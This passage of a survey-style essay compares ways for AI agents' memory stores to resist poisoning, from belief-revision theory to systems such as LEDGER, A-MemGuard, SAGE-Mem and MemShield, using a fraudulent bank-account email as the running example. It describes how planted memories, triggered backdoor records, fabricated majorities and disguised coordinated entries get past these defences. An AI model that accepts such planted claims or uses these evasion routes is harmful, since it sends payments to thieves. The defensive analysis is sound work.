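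With MoM, a later message can undo a change. If the supplier writes in June, "Please disregard our notice about 9026", MoM follows the link from 9026 back to the value it superseded, even though the message doesn't repeat the old number. Qin and Lu tested this on 140 cases in which a mistaken update replaced a true value and a later message withdrew the update. MoM restored the true value in every case where it had accepted the mistake. A version that deleted displaced values restored none, and neither did Graphiti, which had kept the old value but had no operation for reopening it. Graphiti's result is consistent with Zep's advice to edit the dates by hand. However, a thief could misuse automatic restoration by withdrawing a genuine change and bringing back an account that the supplier had closed.

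Keeping a history makes a mistake tolerable if someone notices it before the agent acts, or if the action is easy to undo. An assistant that briefly stores the wrong running time does little harm. If the agent has already paid a thief, restoring 4471 protects the next payment but does not return the money.

### Last-write-wins against weighted evidence

Singh compared last-write-wins with the Bayesian updating in Nous. The first comparison changed only the update rule and used 385 questions about three conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long dialogues between two people. A language model graded the answers, giving last-write-wins 72.46 out of 100 and the Bayesian version 69.62, averaged over four types of question. On a stricter measure based on matching words, last-write-wins scored 36.27 and the Bayesian version 36.77. Differences this small could be chance, so last-write-wins did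 about as well as the more elaborate Bayesian rule.

Singh's explanation is that LoCoMo contains few real conflicts. Most of its questions concern facts that speakers state only once, or facts for which the latest statement is correct. Removing a different feature, which lists every value Nous has seen for an attribute, lowered the grader's score more, to 66.58. Questions such as what someone has painted over the years need the older values as well as the newest, which is another reason to keep the older ones.

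Nous also lacked information about how reliable each source was, and it treated every statement as equally reliable. Under that assumption, Bayesian updating mostly follows whatever people have said recently or often. In a simulation without a language model, Bayesian updating with equal reliabilities scored 67.1, while last-write-wins scored 73.5. When Singh supplied reliabilities that reflected how trustworthy each source was, Bayesian updating scored 100 and last-write-wins scored 74.3.

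For the second comparison, Singh wrote 60 synthetic scenarios in which people make statements about one attribute, some of them false, and the system then has to give its current value. Nous now estimated reliability from wording, so "maybe" lowered a statement's weight and "confirmed" raised it. The other methods were last-write-wins, choosing the most frequent value, and giving a language model all the statements in order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

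| Type of scenario | Nous with confidence weighting | Last-write-wins | Most frequent value | Model reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stable fact with noise | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Conflict between reliable and unreliable statements | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Adversarial | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

Last-write-wins scored perfectly when a fact had simply changed, but poorly when some statements were false. Since it always returns the last value, its score is essentially the share of scenarios in which the last statement was true. Singh set that share by arranging the statements, so the 42% and 25% do not estimate how often the rule would fail in real use, which depends on how often the latest statement an agent receives is false. The groups are also small. If Singh divided the scenarios evenly, each type has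 12, and 42% means five correct answers.

The perfect scores for Nous depend on the scenario design too. In four of the five scenario types, Singh made the true statements sound confident and the false ones hesitant. The adversarial type reversed this, and confidence weighting got every answer wrong, while last-write-wins got 42% right. Singh's headline averages of 100 for Nous and 67 for last-write-wins exclude the adversarial scenarios. Including them lowers the averages to 80 and about 62.

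A second run with more natural hedges, such as "don't quote me", gave nearly the same results, so the system was not just recognising a few stock phrases. The experiment shows that weighing evidence can work better than trusting the newest information when the statements given more weight are more likely to be true. It cannot show how often confident wording accompanies true statements in real conversations, and Singh names a test on real dialogue as the next step.

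Fraud resembles the adversarial scenarios because a thief has an incentive to sound certain, so both rules could accept a thief's email about account 9026. Singh's defence against poisoning limits the weight of a claim according to the channel it came through.

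## Letting the established memory win unless it is outranked

An AI system can keep a stored memory until a source of equal or higher standing contradicts it. A thief can write an email that is both recent and confident, but will find it harder to make it come from the company's own finance manager. Under this rule, account 4471 stays current whatever an unknown sender writes, until someone with authority over the record changes it. This approach is the closest to the idea of an anchor. Its results depend on what gives a memory its standing, which could be its source, a person's confirmation, its age or how much the agent uses it.

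### Revision that can refuse a claim

AGM's success postulate obliges an agent to believe every claim it revises by. David Makinson, one of AGM's three authors, dropped that requirement in 1997 with a method he named screened revision. As Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, describe it, the agent has a set *P* of potential core beliefs that are immune to revision. Only those it currently holds count, so the actual core is the overlap between *P* and the agent's beliefs *K*. With ∘ for the new operation and \* for ordinary revision, the rule for a claim *A* is:

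K ∘ A = K \* A, if A is consistent with P ∩ K

K ∘ A = K, otherwise

In the first case the agent adjusts its other beliefs and leaves the core alone. In the second it changes nothing.

Suppose *P* contains every statement about which account a supplier uses, along with the rule that each supplier has only one. The agent has believed since March that this supplier's account is 4471, so that statement is in the core. The May email says the account is 9026, which contradicts the core, so the agent refuses the claim. If *P* left out the one-account rule, 9026 would be consistent with the core, because a supplier could have two accounts. The agent would then give up its belief that the supplier has only one account and keep both numbers on file, with the thief's number protected as well.

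Hansson and colleagues propose a more general rule, credibility-limited revision. The agent has a set *C* of claims that it finds credible, and accepts only those:

K ∘ A = K \* A, if A ∈ C

K ∘ A = K, otherwise

In the special case where a claim is credible unless the core implies that it is false, the method is a slightly modified version of Makinson's. Hansson and colleagues also discuss what makes *C* sensible. For example, whatever follows from a credible claim should also be credible. But two claims can each be credible without being credible together. For an agent with no account number on file, "the account is 4471" and "the account is not 4471" might be such a pair.

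If we drop the success postulate but keep subexpansion, another AGM postulate, an agent that rejects an implausible claim must accept it when it arrives joined to a plausible one. Hansson and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to believe there is a living dinosaur in Australia and has no opinion on whether a tree species from the same period survives there. The agent would have to believe both claims once someone asserted them together. A thief could exploit this by writing "our new contact is Ms Okafor and our account is 9026". Hansson and colleagues therefore weaken subexpansion so that it applies only when the agent accepts the first claim by itself. This lets the agent refuse the whole message, but it loses the news about Ms Okafor, which may be true. A memory system can avoid this loss by splitting the message into separate claims before judging them.

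Neither rule is enough for a payment agent. If the core consists of the agent's existing beliefs, the agent has to accept any claim consistent with them, including a false note about the user's preferred payment tool. The set *C* also takes no account of who makes a statement. "The account is 9026" is either credible or not, whether it comes from a stranger or from the clerk who has just phoned the supplier. Later work allows finer distinctions than acceptance and refusal. In *Revision by comparison*, Fermé and Rott change beliefs by constraining how plausible statements are relative to one another, but a developer still has to decide where the ranking comes from.

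### Whether holding a belief is a reason to keep it

Epistemic conservatism is the philosophical view that holding a belief is some reason to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* separates three versions. Roderick Chisholm defended the strongest, that merely holding a belief gives it some justification. Gilbert Harman claimed only that people may go on believing something until they have a special reason to stop. Lawrence Sklar claimed, more narrowly, that someone who learns of a rival hypothesis that fits the evidence equally well may keep the one they already believe.

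Harman argues that people forget why they believe most of what they believe, and would have to give up much of it if they had to remember their reasons. An agent is in a similar position when it has a record of account 4471 but no longer has the invoice that the number came from. There is also a practical argument that constant revision wastes effort, but as the encyclopedia points out, saving effort does not make a belief more likely to be true.

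The main objection is that holding a belief is not evidence for it. David Christensen imagines flipping a coin that lands out of sight and deciding to believe that it came up tails. Nobody would call that belief justified, yet conservatism seems to support keeping it. Christensen contrasts this with someone who believes that India has more people than the United States but has forgotten where they learned it. He thinks this belief is reasonable because of other things the person believes, such as that they heard it from a reliable source and that nobody has ever contradicted it. Hamid Vahid replies that the coin is a poor test of Harman's argument, because the believer never had any evidence to forget.

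The number 4471 in a memory store may have come from an invoice that the system later deleted, or a model may have invented it while summarising a conversation. If the store keeps only the number, nobody can tell which happened, even if the record has been there for months. A payment to 4471 that the supplier has acknowledged is much better evidence that the number is correct.

Some critics argue that conservatism can't be assessed because no real person has a "bare" belief, one unconnected to other beliefs, memories or circumstances. Holtrop, in *Epistemic Conservatism beyond mere belief*, answers that the view doesn't depend on such beliefs existing, and that a better test is how well the view fits firm intuitions about holding a belief. In software, a developer can easily create something close to a bare belief by storing a value without its source or date.

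### LEDGER's trust tiers

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) is a memory system for agents that work on the same software over many sessions. It bases a memory's standing on its source. A language model reads each session and proposes claims, and fixed rules decide what happens to them. Before the rules apply, a check discards any claim whose value does not appear in the message it cites. This would catch an account number the model invented, but not one taken from the sentence "do not pay 9026".

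Each kind of source has a trust level. User messages, the results of tools and changes to the code have level 3. Documents have level 2, and the assistant's own messages and tool calls have level 1. LEDGER compares the level of a new claim with the level of the value already in the slot and applies one of five rules:

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restate | The claim has the same value as the current entry | Adds the message to the entry's provenance and keeps the higher trust level |
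| Supersede | The value differs and the source is at least as trusted as the current entry | Closes the current entry and opens a new one |
| Dispute | The value differs and the source is less trusted | Keeps the claim for audit and never retrieves it |
| Introduce | The slot has no current value and the source has level 2 or 3 | Opens an entry |
| Hold | The slot has no current value and the source has level 1 | Keeps the value as unconfirmed until a trusted source states it |

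LEDGER therefore resembles credibility-limited revision with a set *C* that depends on who is speaking. A conflicting claim is credible when

trust(new source) ≥ trust(current entry)

Islam and colleagues trace the rules on a single fact, the version of a database program called PostgreSQL that a payments service uses. The README in the trace is a file of documentation, and the log is a tool's record of an upgrade:

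| Day | Source and trust level | Claim | What LEDGER does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User (3) | PostgreSQL 14 | Introduces the value |
| 3 | README (2) | PostgreSQL 12 | Disputes the claim and keeps it for audit |
| 5 | User (3) | PostgreSQL 14 | Restates the value |
| 9 | Migration log (3) | PostgreSQL 16 | Supersedes version 14, which stays on record for days 1 to 9 |
| 12 | User (3) | "Forget the database" | Erases both entries, the dispute and the messages behind them |

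If someone asks on day 7, LEDGER answers version 14. On day 10 it answers version 16, but still gives 14 if the question is about day 6. On day 13 it declines to answer and cites the user's deletion request. It no longer stores the value, only a marker showing that someone deleted the slot.

LEDGER rejects the README's value on day 3 because the README has less standing than the user. It accepts the log's value on day 9 because the log has the same standing as the user and is newer, and LEDGER applies last-write-wins among equals. The order of arrival matters too. If the README had come first, version 12 would have entered at level 2, and a user who repeated it would have raised it to level 3, where later documents could not replace it. Islam and colleagues let documents introduce values because a document is often the first place a fact appears. When they tried holding those values until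 a more trusted source confirmed them, LEDGER lost nine correct answers in their synthetic test and gained none.

In the supplier example, the outcome depends on how account 4471 got into the store. The agent took it from an invoice, which is a document and so has level 2. If the May email also counts as a document, it has the same level, and 9026 becomes the current account. If the finance manager had typed 4471 into the conversation, the record would have level 3 and LEDGER would dispute the email. But if the agent fetches its mail with a tool and the system labels the text as a tool result, the email has level 3 and could replace even the finance manager's number. These tiers make sense for a coding agent, whose tool results are mostly the output of programs, but an agent that reads mail or web pages needs different ones.

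The protection also covers only conflicts that LEDGER detects. If LEDGER misses a merge, the email could introduce 9026 in an empty slot, where there is no existing value for it to conflict with. LEDGER+EP, a version with a second store, also searches the raw conversation. The rules do not filter that text, so a value that LEDGER has marked as disputed can still reach the model that writes the answer.

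LEDGER also ignores dates written in the text and treats each value as correct from the date of the message that states it. If the finance manager reports on 10 May that the account changed on 1 May, LEDGER lists the old account, 4471, as correct until 10 May. This stops anyone from backdating a claim, but it gives the wrong account for a payment made on 5 May.

### When the ranking is wrong

LEDGER's rules pick the right value only if the ranking of sources matches their real reliability. Islam and colleagues state this as an assumption and justify it by saying that users know their own setup; tools and code changes show the state of the system directly; documents are often right but can be out of date; and the assistant's statements are guesses or intentions.

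They concede that the policy fails in two ways when the assumption is false. A newer, correct document cannot override an older statement by the user, and a wrong tool result can override a correct one. Suppose the user says in March that a service runs on PostgreSQL 14. In June a colleague upgrades it to 16 and corrects the README, but the agent never sees the log. LEDGER marks version 16 as disputed and keeps answering 14. It never retrieves disputed values, so its answer doesn't mention the conflicting README.

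The rules do not count disputes, so ten documents giving version 16 have no more effect than one. This is hard to defend even for an epistemic conservative. The encyclopedia's objection to Sklar's version of conservatism is that someone who keeps meeting equally good rivals to their belief should become less sure of it. Under this rule, an invoice, a signed letter and a notice on the supplier's official website could all give a new account number, and the agent would still pay the one the finance manager once typed.

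How often this would happen is unknown. In the synthetic workload that Islam and colleagues built, only documents and the assistant contradicted established facts, and the answer key treated those contradictions as false. They acknowledge that this tests whether a system follows the trust policy, not whether the policy is right. They did not measure how often real messages break the ranking or compare it with another ranking.

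### Asking the user to confirm

A system can avoid suppressing a correct document by showing the conflict to someone. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan proposes such a system for Forcepoint, the company behind the travel-assistant demonstration. It records each memory's source, date and risk score, and whether the user has confirmed it. If a new memory contradicts a stored one, its score rises by 40 and the system holds it until the user confirms it. Phrases such as "from now on" add 30, as does a contact or vendor new to the organisation. Any change to banking details adds 20, whatever its source.

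The May email would score at least 60, for the contradiction and the banking details, and probably 90 if the system counted "for all future payments" as an attempt to influence later behaviour. Account 4471 would stay in the store while the user decided. The system would also ask the user about a genuine letter from the supplier, so the letter could still be accepted, whereas in LEDGER it could not override a user's statement.

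Faizan's conflict rule favors a stored memory simply because it is already there. The rule does not compare the sources of the old and new values, or require that anyone ever confirmed the old one. If the fraudulent email had arrived before the first real invoice, 9026 would be on file and the system would hold the supplier's real number for confirmation. Confirmation is a better basis for protection when the user has evidence that the agent lacks. A clerk can settle the matter by calling the supplier on a known number, but if the clerk replies to the email to ask whether it is genuine, the thief will say that it is. A clerk who faces many such questions may also stop checking.

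Faizan includes a short program to illustrate the idea and warns that it is not production code. The program leaves out the contradiction check, so it offers no evidence about how well holding conflicts works. It gives a memory 25 points for each of several warning signs, such as the words "official" or "urgent", and another 25 if the user has not confirmed it, then refuses to use any memory that scores 50 or more. An unconfirmed record that read "The supplier's account ends in 9026" would score 25, and the program would present it as verified memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* criticizes scoring more generally, saying that it makes poisoning harder but does not change what the agent treats as true once a false memory gets through. Faizan does suggest scoring memories again at retrieval, which would give the system a second chance to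 catch a false one.

### Protecting memories by their importance

A system could also protect a memory according to how much else depends on it. *Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026) proposes this for personal assistants that build up linked notes about one user. The paper presents a design, without an implementation or test results. Its central idea is "memory gravity", which measures how badly removing a note would disrupt the rest. Miteski compares gravity to AGM's entrenchment, except that gravity comes from the links between notes.

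Gravity is one part of a score, vitality, that determines which notes the system keeps in full:

vitality = w₁ × (1 / days since last access) + w₂ × number of accesses + w₃ × usefulness + w₄ × gravity − w₅ × distortion

Usefulness reflects whether the user liked the results of acting on the note, and distortion is the damage from repeated summarising. Miteski does not set the weights. A note that the agent read yesterday gets a recency term of 1 and one last read a month ago gets about 0.03, so age without use counts against a memory. In LEDGER, age makes no difference, and an entry from last year has exactly the protection that its source gave it. Miteski's system compresses notes with low vitality into summaries but spares those with enough gravity, so an important note survives even if the agent rarely opens it.

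The system holds new claims in a buffer and does not change the notes until a scheduled review, perhaps nightly or weekly. The review compares the new claims with each other and with the notes. If a single source contradicts an important note once, the system normally keeps the claim as a minority view and leaves the note unchanged. Miteski lets developers give highly trusted sources more initial weight, but does not define which sources qualify.

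The record of account 4471 would probably have high gravity, since the supplier's invoices and payments all refer to it. The email about 9026 would go into the buffer, and the next payment would go to 4471. But how much other records depend on a memory is a poor sign of whether it is true. If 9026 belonged to a thief and the agent had paid it for several months, those payments and any stored write-ups of them would refer to 9026 and give it gravity too.

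Miteski's main safeguard against protected errors is an audit. The system periodically suspends a high-gravity note and repeats the queries that used it. If the results get worse, the system restores the note. If they stay the same, the note loses gravity, and if they improve, the system archives it. A note that keeps leading to bad outcomes over several audits loses its protection, however many other notes depend on it. This test could easily give the wrong result for a false bank account. Without the note, the agent has no account number to pay, so its performance appears to get worse and the audit restores the thief's account. The bad outcome becomes visible only when the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid. Miteski acknowledges that the audit's sensitivity is an unsolved problem.

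The buffer offers another way to displace an important memory, one that LEDGER lacks. Three waiting claims that support one another carry more weight than one, and claims from diverse sources that contradict the established note over several reviews can eventually replace it. Miteski does not specify how many reviews this should take or how diverse the sources have to be.

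## Letting agreement among memories decide

Miteski's buffer gives a waiting claim more weight when other claims support it. Some researchers go further and use no anchors. They think no single memory is trustworthy enough to test all the others against, so the system should compare each memory with related ones and distrust any that disagrees with the rest. An agent with several records of account 4471 and one of account 9026 would pay 4471, even without information about which source was more reliable.

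The hospital experiment by Sunil and colleagues gives this view some support. A few legitimate records in the store stopped most of the attacks, even though nobody had marked them as trusted.

### How A-MemGuard works

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a defence built on this kind of comparison. The defence addresses memories that look harmless until a particular task comes up. For example, a note telling the agent to prioritise emails that look urgent is reasonable for most mail, but it helps an attacker who sends a phishing message. A filter that checks the note by itself has little basis for rejecting it.

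A-MemGuard therefore checks memories at the moment the agent is about to use them. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay the supplier's May invoice:

1. The system retrieves several related memories, four in most of the tests. Here they are the March record of account 4471, a write-up of April's payment, the supplier's receipt for that payment, and a note from the May email about account 9026.
2. For each memory separately, the model explains how it would handle the task if it relied on that memory. It then shortens the explanation to a reasoning path, a chain of entities and relations such as "invoice → comes from → supplier → receives payment at → 4471". The fourth path ends in 9026.
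3. A language model reads all four paths and writes a "consensus plan" from the most common or most coherent reasoning. It compares each path with the plan and flags the fourth. The agent then works without the memory behind that path.
4. The system saves the flagged path as a lesson in a second memory. Before the agent acts, the system compares its proposed plan with the saved lessons, and if one is similar, the agent has to reconsider.

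The lessons are there to stop poisoned records from producing more poisoned records.

Step 3 relies on a language model's judgement, and Wei and colleagues tried two ways of replacing that judgement with a calculation. The first measured how far each path's embedding lay from the average of the group. It never kept the planted record out, and the attack still succeeded in 72% to 100% of cases, depending on the threshold. The second identified paths that belonged to no cluster. At two settings it kept out every planted record, but accuracy on ordinary tasks was only about 40%.

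### What the defence achieved

The main tests used an attack called AgentPoison, which plants records that have an effect only when a trigger appears in the user's request. Wei and colleagues ran it against an agent that answers questions about hospital records and another that answers general-knowledge questions. Each agent used either GPT-4o-mini or a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and one of two search methods, DPR or REALM. The table gives the hospital results as percentages, first without A-MemGuard and then with it:

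| Model and search method | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success on the whole task | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 36.2 | 83.0 → 71.3 |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 36.2 | 62.5 → 63.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 2.1 | 100 → 12.8 | 76.6 → 75.1 |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100 → 0 | 100 → 6.4 | 48.9 → 39.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That matches the retrieval results, but attack success on the whole task fell by between 64% and 94%. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the attacker's aim, since tasks went wrong far more often than planted records got through.

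The effect on general-knowledge questions was smaller. Attack success on the whole task fell from between 28% and 54% to between 18% and 43%, and the smallest drop was from 48.1% to 42.9%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose in three of the four configurations and fell by about five points in the other. Wei and colleagues describe the harm to ordinary work as minimal, which is fair for some configurations, but two of the hospital agents lost about ten points or more.

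They also tested an indirect attack of the MINJA type. The defence cut the attack's average success rate from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 66.3% to 23.3% with Llama. On the hospital tasks, it roughly doubled the text the models had to process, from about 3,600 tokens to 7,800. *MEMSAD* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, points out that this extra processing recurs with every query and grows with the number of memories retrieved.

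Wei and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that comparing paths provided most of the protection. In one hospital configuration, removing the lessons raised attack success from 36% to 41%, and removing the comparison as well raised it to 71%. Retrieving eight memories instead of two also cut attack success from 42% to 4% and raised accuracy on ordinary tasks from 47% to 66%.

Other researchers later found much less protection. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, adapted A-MemGuard to their own benchmark, which covers five ways of interfering with how an agent forms memories, and tested it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. Average attack success fell from 58.8% to 50.6%, the largest drop among the five defences they tried. Nearly all of the drop came from attacks that change the order in which the agent processes genuine experiences. When the attacker instead replaced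 part of the agent's history with fabricated supporting records, the rate fell only from 66.2% to 63.9%. Testing an adapted version on a different task may understate how well A-MemGuard works. Still, fabricated supporting records should be the hardest attack for a defence based on agreement to stop.

### When a majority is likely to be right

Suppose the agent retrieves five memories about the supplier's account, and each has a 20% chance of being false. If it relied on one of them, it would be wrong 20% of the time. If it follows the majority, it goes wrong only when at least three of the five are false. Provided that the errors are independent, meaning that one memory being false makes the others no more likely to be false, the probability is:

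P(3 or more false) = 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵

= 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058

The majority is therefore wrong about 5.8% of the time. With nine memories, the figure falls to about 2%. This is the reasoning of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. For account numbers, the true risk would be lower still, because three independent misprints would rarely produce the same wrong number.

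All of this depends on the memories being independent. If all five summarize the same March invoice, a misprint in the invoice makes all five wrong. The majority is then wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single memory would be, even though the agreement makes it look better supported.

An attacker breaks independence on purpose. The next table shows what happens when some of the five memories are planted and the rest still have a 20% chance of being false. It makes the worst-case assumption that every false memory gives the attacker's account number:

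| Planted memories among the five | Chance of a false majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 18.1% |
| 2 | 48.8% |
| 3 | 100% |

An attacker who places three of the five memories wins every time, however accurate the other two are. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the store is malicious. That is reasonable for the store as a whole, but A-MemGuard compares only the few memories that a search returns. A store with 1,000 true records and three false ones meets the assumption, yet the false ones can still be most of what the agent retrieves if the attacker wrote them to match the query. Wei and colleagues' consensus plan takes coherence into account as well as frequency, so three planted memories might not always win there, but there is no reason they would be less coherent than two true ones.

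Retrieving a larger group of memories, such as eight, helps if the attacker has planted only a few records that match the query. But an attacker who can write one record can often write ten. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) objects more generally that an attacker can plant many similar entries until they become the norm.

### Asking the same model several times

Some systems look for agreement among a model's own answers. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, use this to decide whether a claim should enter the store at all. They are mainly concerned with a model's own mistakes, such as recording that Alice graduated in 2015 when the text gives 2012. The system shows the model the source text *c* and the claim *m*, and asks it to rate how well the text supports the claim, from 0 to 1. It repeats the question *K* times, normally five, and averages the scores *s*:

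p̂ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The system stores the claim if the average is at least 0.7.

Zhang and Li tested this method on synthetic data, using five short texts, such as a recipe and a library record, to produce 1,000 correct facts and 1,000 altered ones. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, the share of stored facts that were false fell from 50% to 1.2%, and the system kept all the correct ones. They treat this result as an upper limit because the texts are short and unambiguous.

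Real conversations were much harder. Zhang and Li took 50 facts from long LoCoMo dialogues and made a false version of each by changing one detail. The false share of what the system stored fell from 50% to 34.1%, but the system also rejected 42% of the correct facts, even though the researchers had already put them in the store to give it something to check against. The stored text supported many of the rejected facts only indirectly. With personal details from shorter conversations, the system kept 93% of the correct facts, and 36.7% of what it stored was false. The tests used equal numbers of true and false facts, so these figures imply that the system accepted about 30% of the false LoCoMo facts and more than half of the false personal details.

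Repeating the question made little difference. On the synthetic data, with a threshold that rose as the store filled, 6.9% of Qwen's stored facts were false when it answered once and 5.6% when it answered ten times. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 0.2% either way. Raising a fixed threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 helped Qwen much more, cutting the false share from 6.9% to 1.2%. Repetition can reduce random variation in the model's scores, but it cannot add evidence that the text lacks. A model that misreads a passage will usually misread it again, so its ten answers are far from independent.

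In the supplier example, the result depends on the text that the system gives the model. If that text is the May email, all five scores should be close to 1, whoever sent it. In the conversation tests, the gate searched the memory store for supporting text. If it did the same for the supplier, it would find 4471, score the claim about 9026 near zero and reject it, even if the supplier had changed banks. Zhang and Li acknowledge that consistency is only a proxy for correctness and recommend their method mainly for facts taken from documents and tools.

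Counting answers can also go wrong when runs word the same answer differently. *SMSR* (2026) describes a "consistent minority effect" in systems that run the agent several times and choose the most frequent answer by comparing text. Suppose three runs answer "4471", "the account on the March invoice" and "the same account as last time", all meaning the same account, while two answer "9026". The system counts the first three as different answers and picks 9026, which has two votes. Grouping answers by meaning before counting them would prevent this.

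### Requiring independent support

A system could require independent support before accepting anything as a belief. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) describes one that does, SAGE-Mem, a memory system for agents that handle images as well as text. SAGE-Mem separates evidence from belief. The agent may keep an observation as evidence, but the system promotes it to belief only if it has enough support, the support is independent, and nothing conflicts with it.

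The system would store the May email as evidence that someone gave 9026 as the account. A second email from the same sender should not count as independent support, but confirmation through a call to the supplier's known number should, because whoever controls the email account is unlikely to also control the phone. Even after that call, the claim would conflict with the record of 4471, so a system that applied the third condition strictly would not promote the claim until someone had dealt with the old record.

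Pandey added false content to long LoCoMo conversations and compared SAGE-Mem with MMA, a system that filters memories only at retrieval. MMA stored every planted item, and 15.8% of attacks succeeded at retrieval. SAGE-Mem stored 0.4% of planted items, and no attacks succeeded at retrieval, which Pandey reports as a rate of at most 0.2% given the size of the test. However, SAGE-Mem completed only 41.8% of its legitimate work under attack, compared with 65.5% for MMA. The abstract of *Before It Persists* gives slightly different figures, 46.0% and 64.2%. A third system, RSum, kept planted items out almost as well as SAGE-Mem, so the result does not show that the independence condition was responsible.

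Web browsing was harder. In a test with five kinds of attack, including false text in images and captions, SAGE-Mem still let 25.5% of attacks write to memory. A version with extra rules for web content, BrowseGuard-Extended, cut this to 3.7%, but the share of legitimate work completed under attack fell from 19.8% to 9.5%. In this test, a general requirement for support and independence was not enough without rules adapted to the channels the attacks came through.

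Systems such as SAGE-Mem and ConsistencyGate check a claim when it enters the store. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that a check at that point can use only the claim, its source channel and the memories stored so far. It can't detect that two harmless-looking notes will cause trouble when a later task combines them. A-MemGuard can catch such a case because it examines the memories the agent is about to combine. *MEMSAD* recommends using both kinds of check.

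### Looking for signs of coordination

Another response is to look for groups of memories that someone seems to have planted together. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, do this with metadata, the information a store keeps about each record. When the agent retrieves a batch of memories, their system calculates three numbers before reading any of the content:

- time overlap = pairs written close together ÷ all pairs
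- writer overlap = 1 − (different writers ÷ memories)
- context overlap = largest group with the same context tag ÷ memories

In one example, an agent is asked whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. It retrieves four entries. Three support the wrong answer, yes, and come from one writer, in one session, within four seconds. The fourth is an older, legitimate definition. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, which gives a time overlap of 0.5. Two writers among four entries give a writer overlap of 0.5, and the shared session gives a context overlap of 0.75. A formula combines these into a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the system flags the batch. If the score had been below the threshold, a language model would have judged each entry in turn.

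The researchers tested this in 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets. The language model alone caught 38% of poisoned batches on average, and none with Mistral-7B. The metadata check alone caught 99%, as did the full system, so the language model added almost nothing to detection in these tests. The full system needed about a third as many model calls as judging every entry.

It also raised a false alarm on 9.6% of clean batches. The workshop abstract by Deshmukh and Das mentions a bound of about 8.2%, which comes from setting the language model's threshold on 30 clean batches with a target error of 5%:

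0.05 + 1 / (30 + 1) ≈ 0.082

That bound applies to the language model's part of the decision. The metadata check has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean batches exceed it, which would explain how the total false alarm rate can exceed the bound. In 23 of the 48 combinations, the false alarm rate was above 10%.

The 99% detection rate depends on attacks matching MemShield's assumptions: at least two of the four retrieved entries are poisoned, and they share writers, arrive in a burst and reuse a context tag. A single false record, such as the note from the May email, is outside its scope. Detection fell to 73% when the attacker used different writers, to 87% when they spread the entries out over time, and to 47% when they hid all three signs. Deshmukh and colleagues say that hiding all three turns the attack into the single-entry case, but the two cases are alike only in the signs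 available to the detector. An attacker with three well-disguised entries among the five still controls the majority.

The check also needs accurate metadata. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a comparable defence for groups of agents, states that its evaluation does not cover an attacker who forges these records. Legitimate memories can also share an origin. If the agent pays the supplier's three outstanding invoices in one afternoon and records each payment, the three memories share a writer, time and session. That makes them poor evidence for one another, but it doesn't mean any of them is malicious.

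### One true correction against many old memories

Now suppose the May email is genuine and the supplier has moved banks. The store holds four memories of 4471 and one of 9026, so the majority is wrong. The probability calculation doesn't account for this because it treats false memories as occasional errors. When the account changes, every memory of the old one goes out of date at once, so the errors are again not independent.

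The mistake can then reinforce itself. The agent pays 4471 and records the payment, so five memories now support 4471 and one supports 9026. A-MemGuard would also save the reasoning that led to 9026 as a lesson, so if the supplier sent a second genuine notice, the agent could already have a stored warning against it. Wei and colleagues' threat model includes users who notice a problem and correct the agent, but they report results for attacks and ordinary tasks, not for whether such a correction survives.

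Some evidence suggests that A-MemGuard often mistakes legitimate memories for suspicious ones. *MAFIA* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard's official code, running on GPT-5.4 mini with hospital records, flagged between 41% and 48% of the harmless memories retrieved. Those memories were not corrections, so the figures do not measure how often A-MemGuard would lose a correction. They do suggest that a true memory can look out of place for reasons unrelated to an attack.

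A system could protect corrections by comparing only memories about the present. It would then ignore the four older memories and accept 9026, but it would also accept a thief's account number with the same start date.

It could instead count sources. If the four memories of 4471 all go back to the March invoice, they amount to one source, and the email is another. That tie gives the agent a reason to have someone phone the supplier, whose answer would be evidence independent of both. For this to work, the system has to know where each memory came from, even after the agent has summarised it and used it in other records.

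## Letting the origin of a claim decide

Some researchers would go further than counting sources and let a claim's origin decide how much effect the claim can have. They argue that an attacker who writes a claim also controls most of the other evidence a system could use to judge it. The thief who emails about account 9026 can choose confident wording, and can produce agreement by sending the email five times or putting the same number on a web page. The thief has much less control over the channel, because an email from outside the company arrives as an outside email whatever it contains.

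*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) shows how little a system can learn from a claim's wording. The test used Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, and 120 questions from LongMemEval. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a plausible false answer, such as 15 Spotify playlists when the user had 20. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

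Aegis screens the text of every new memory in up to four stages, the last of which is a language model. This screening refused none of the 360 false memories, though in a separate test it caught 83% of instructions hidden in tool results. Karunanidhi doubts that a better filter would help, since only the number in the playlist memory is wrong, and a filter that already had the right number would make the memory unnecessary.

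### Provenance as a preference in search

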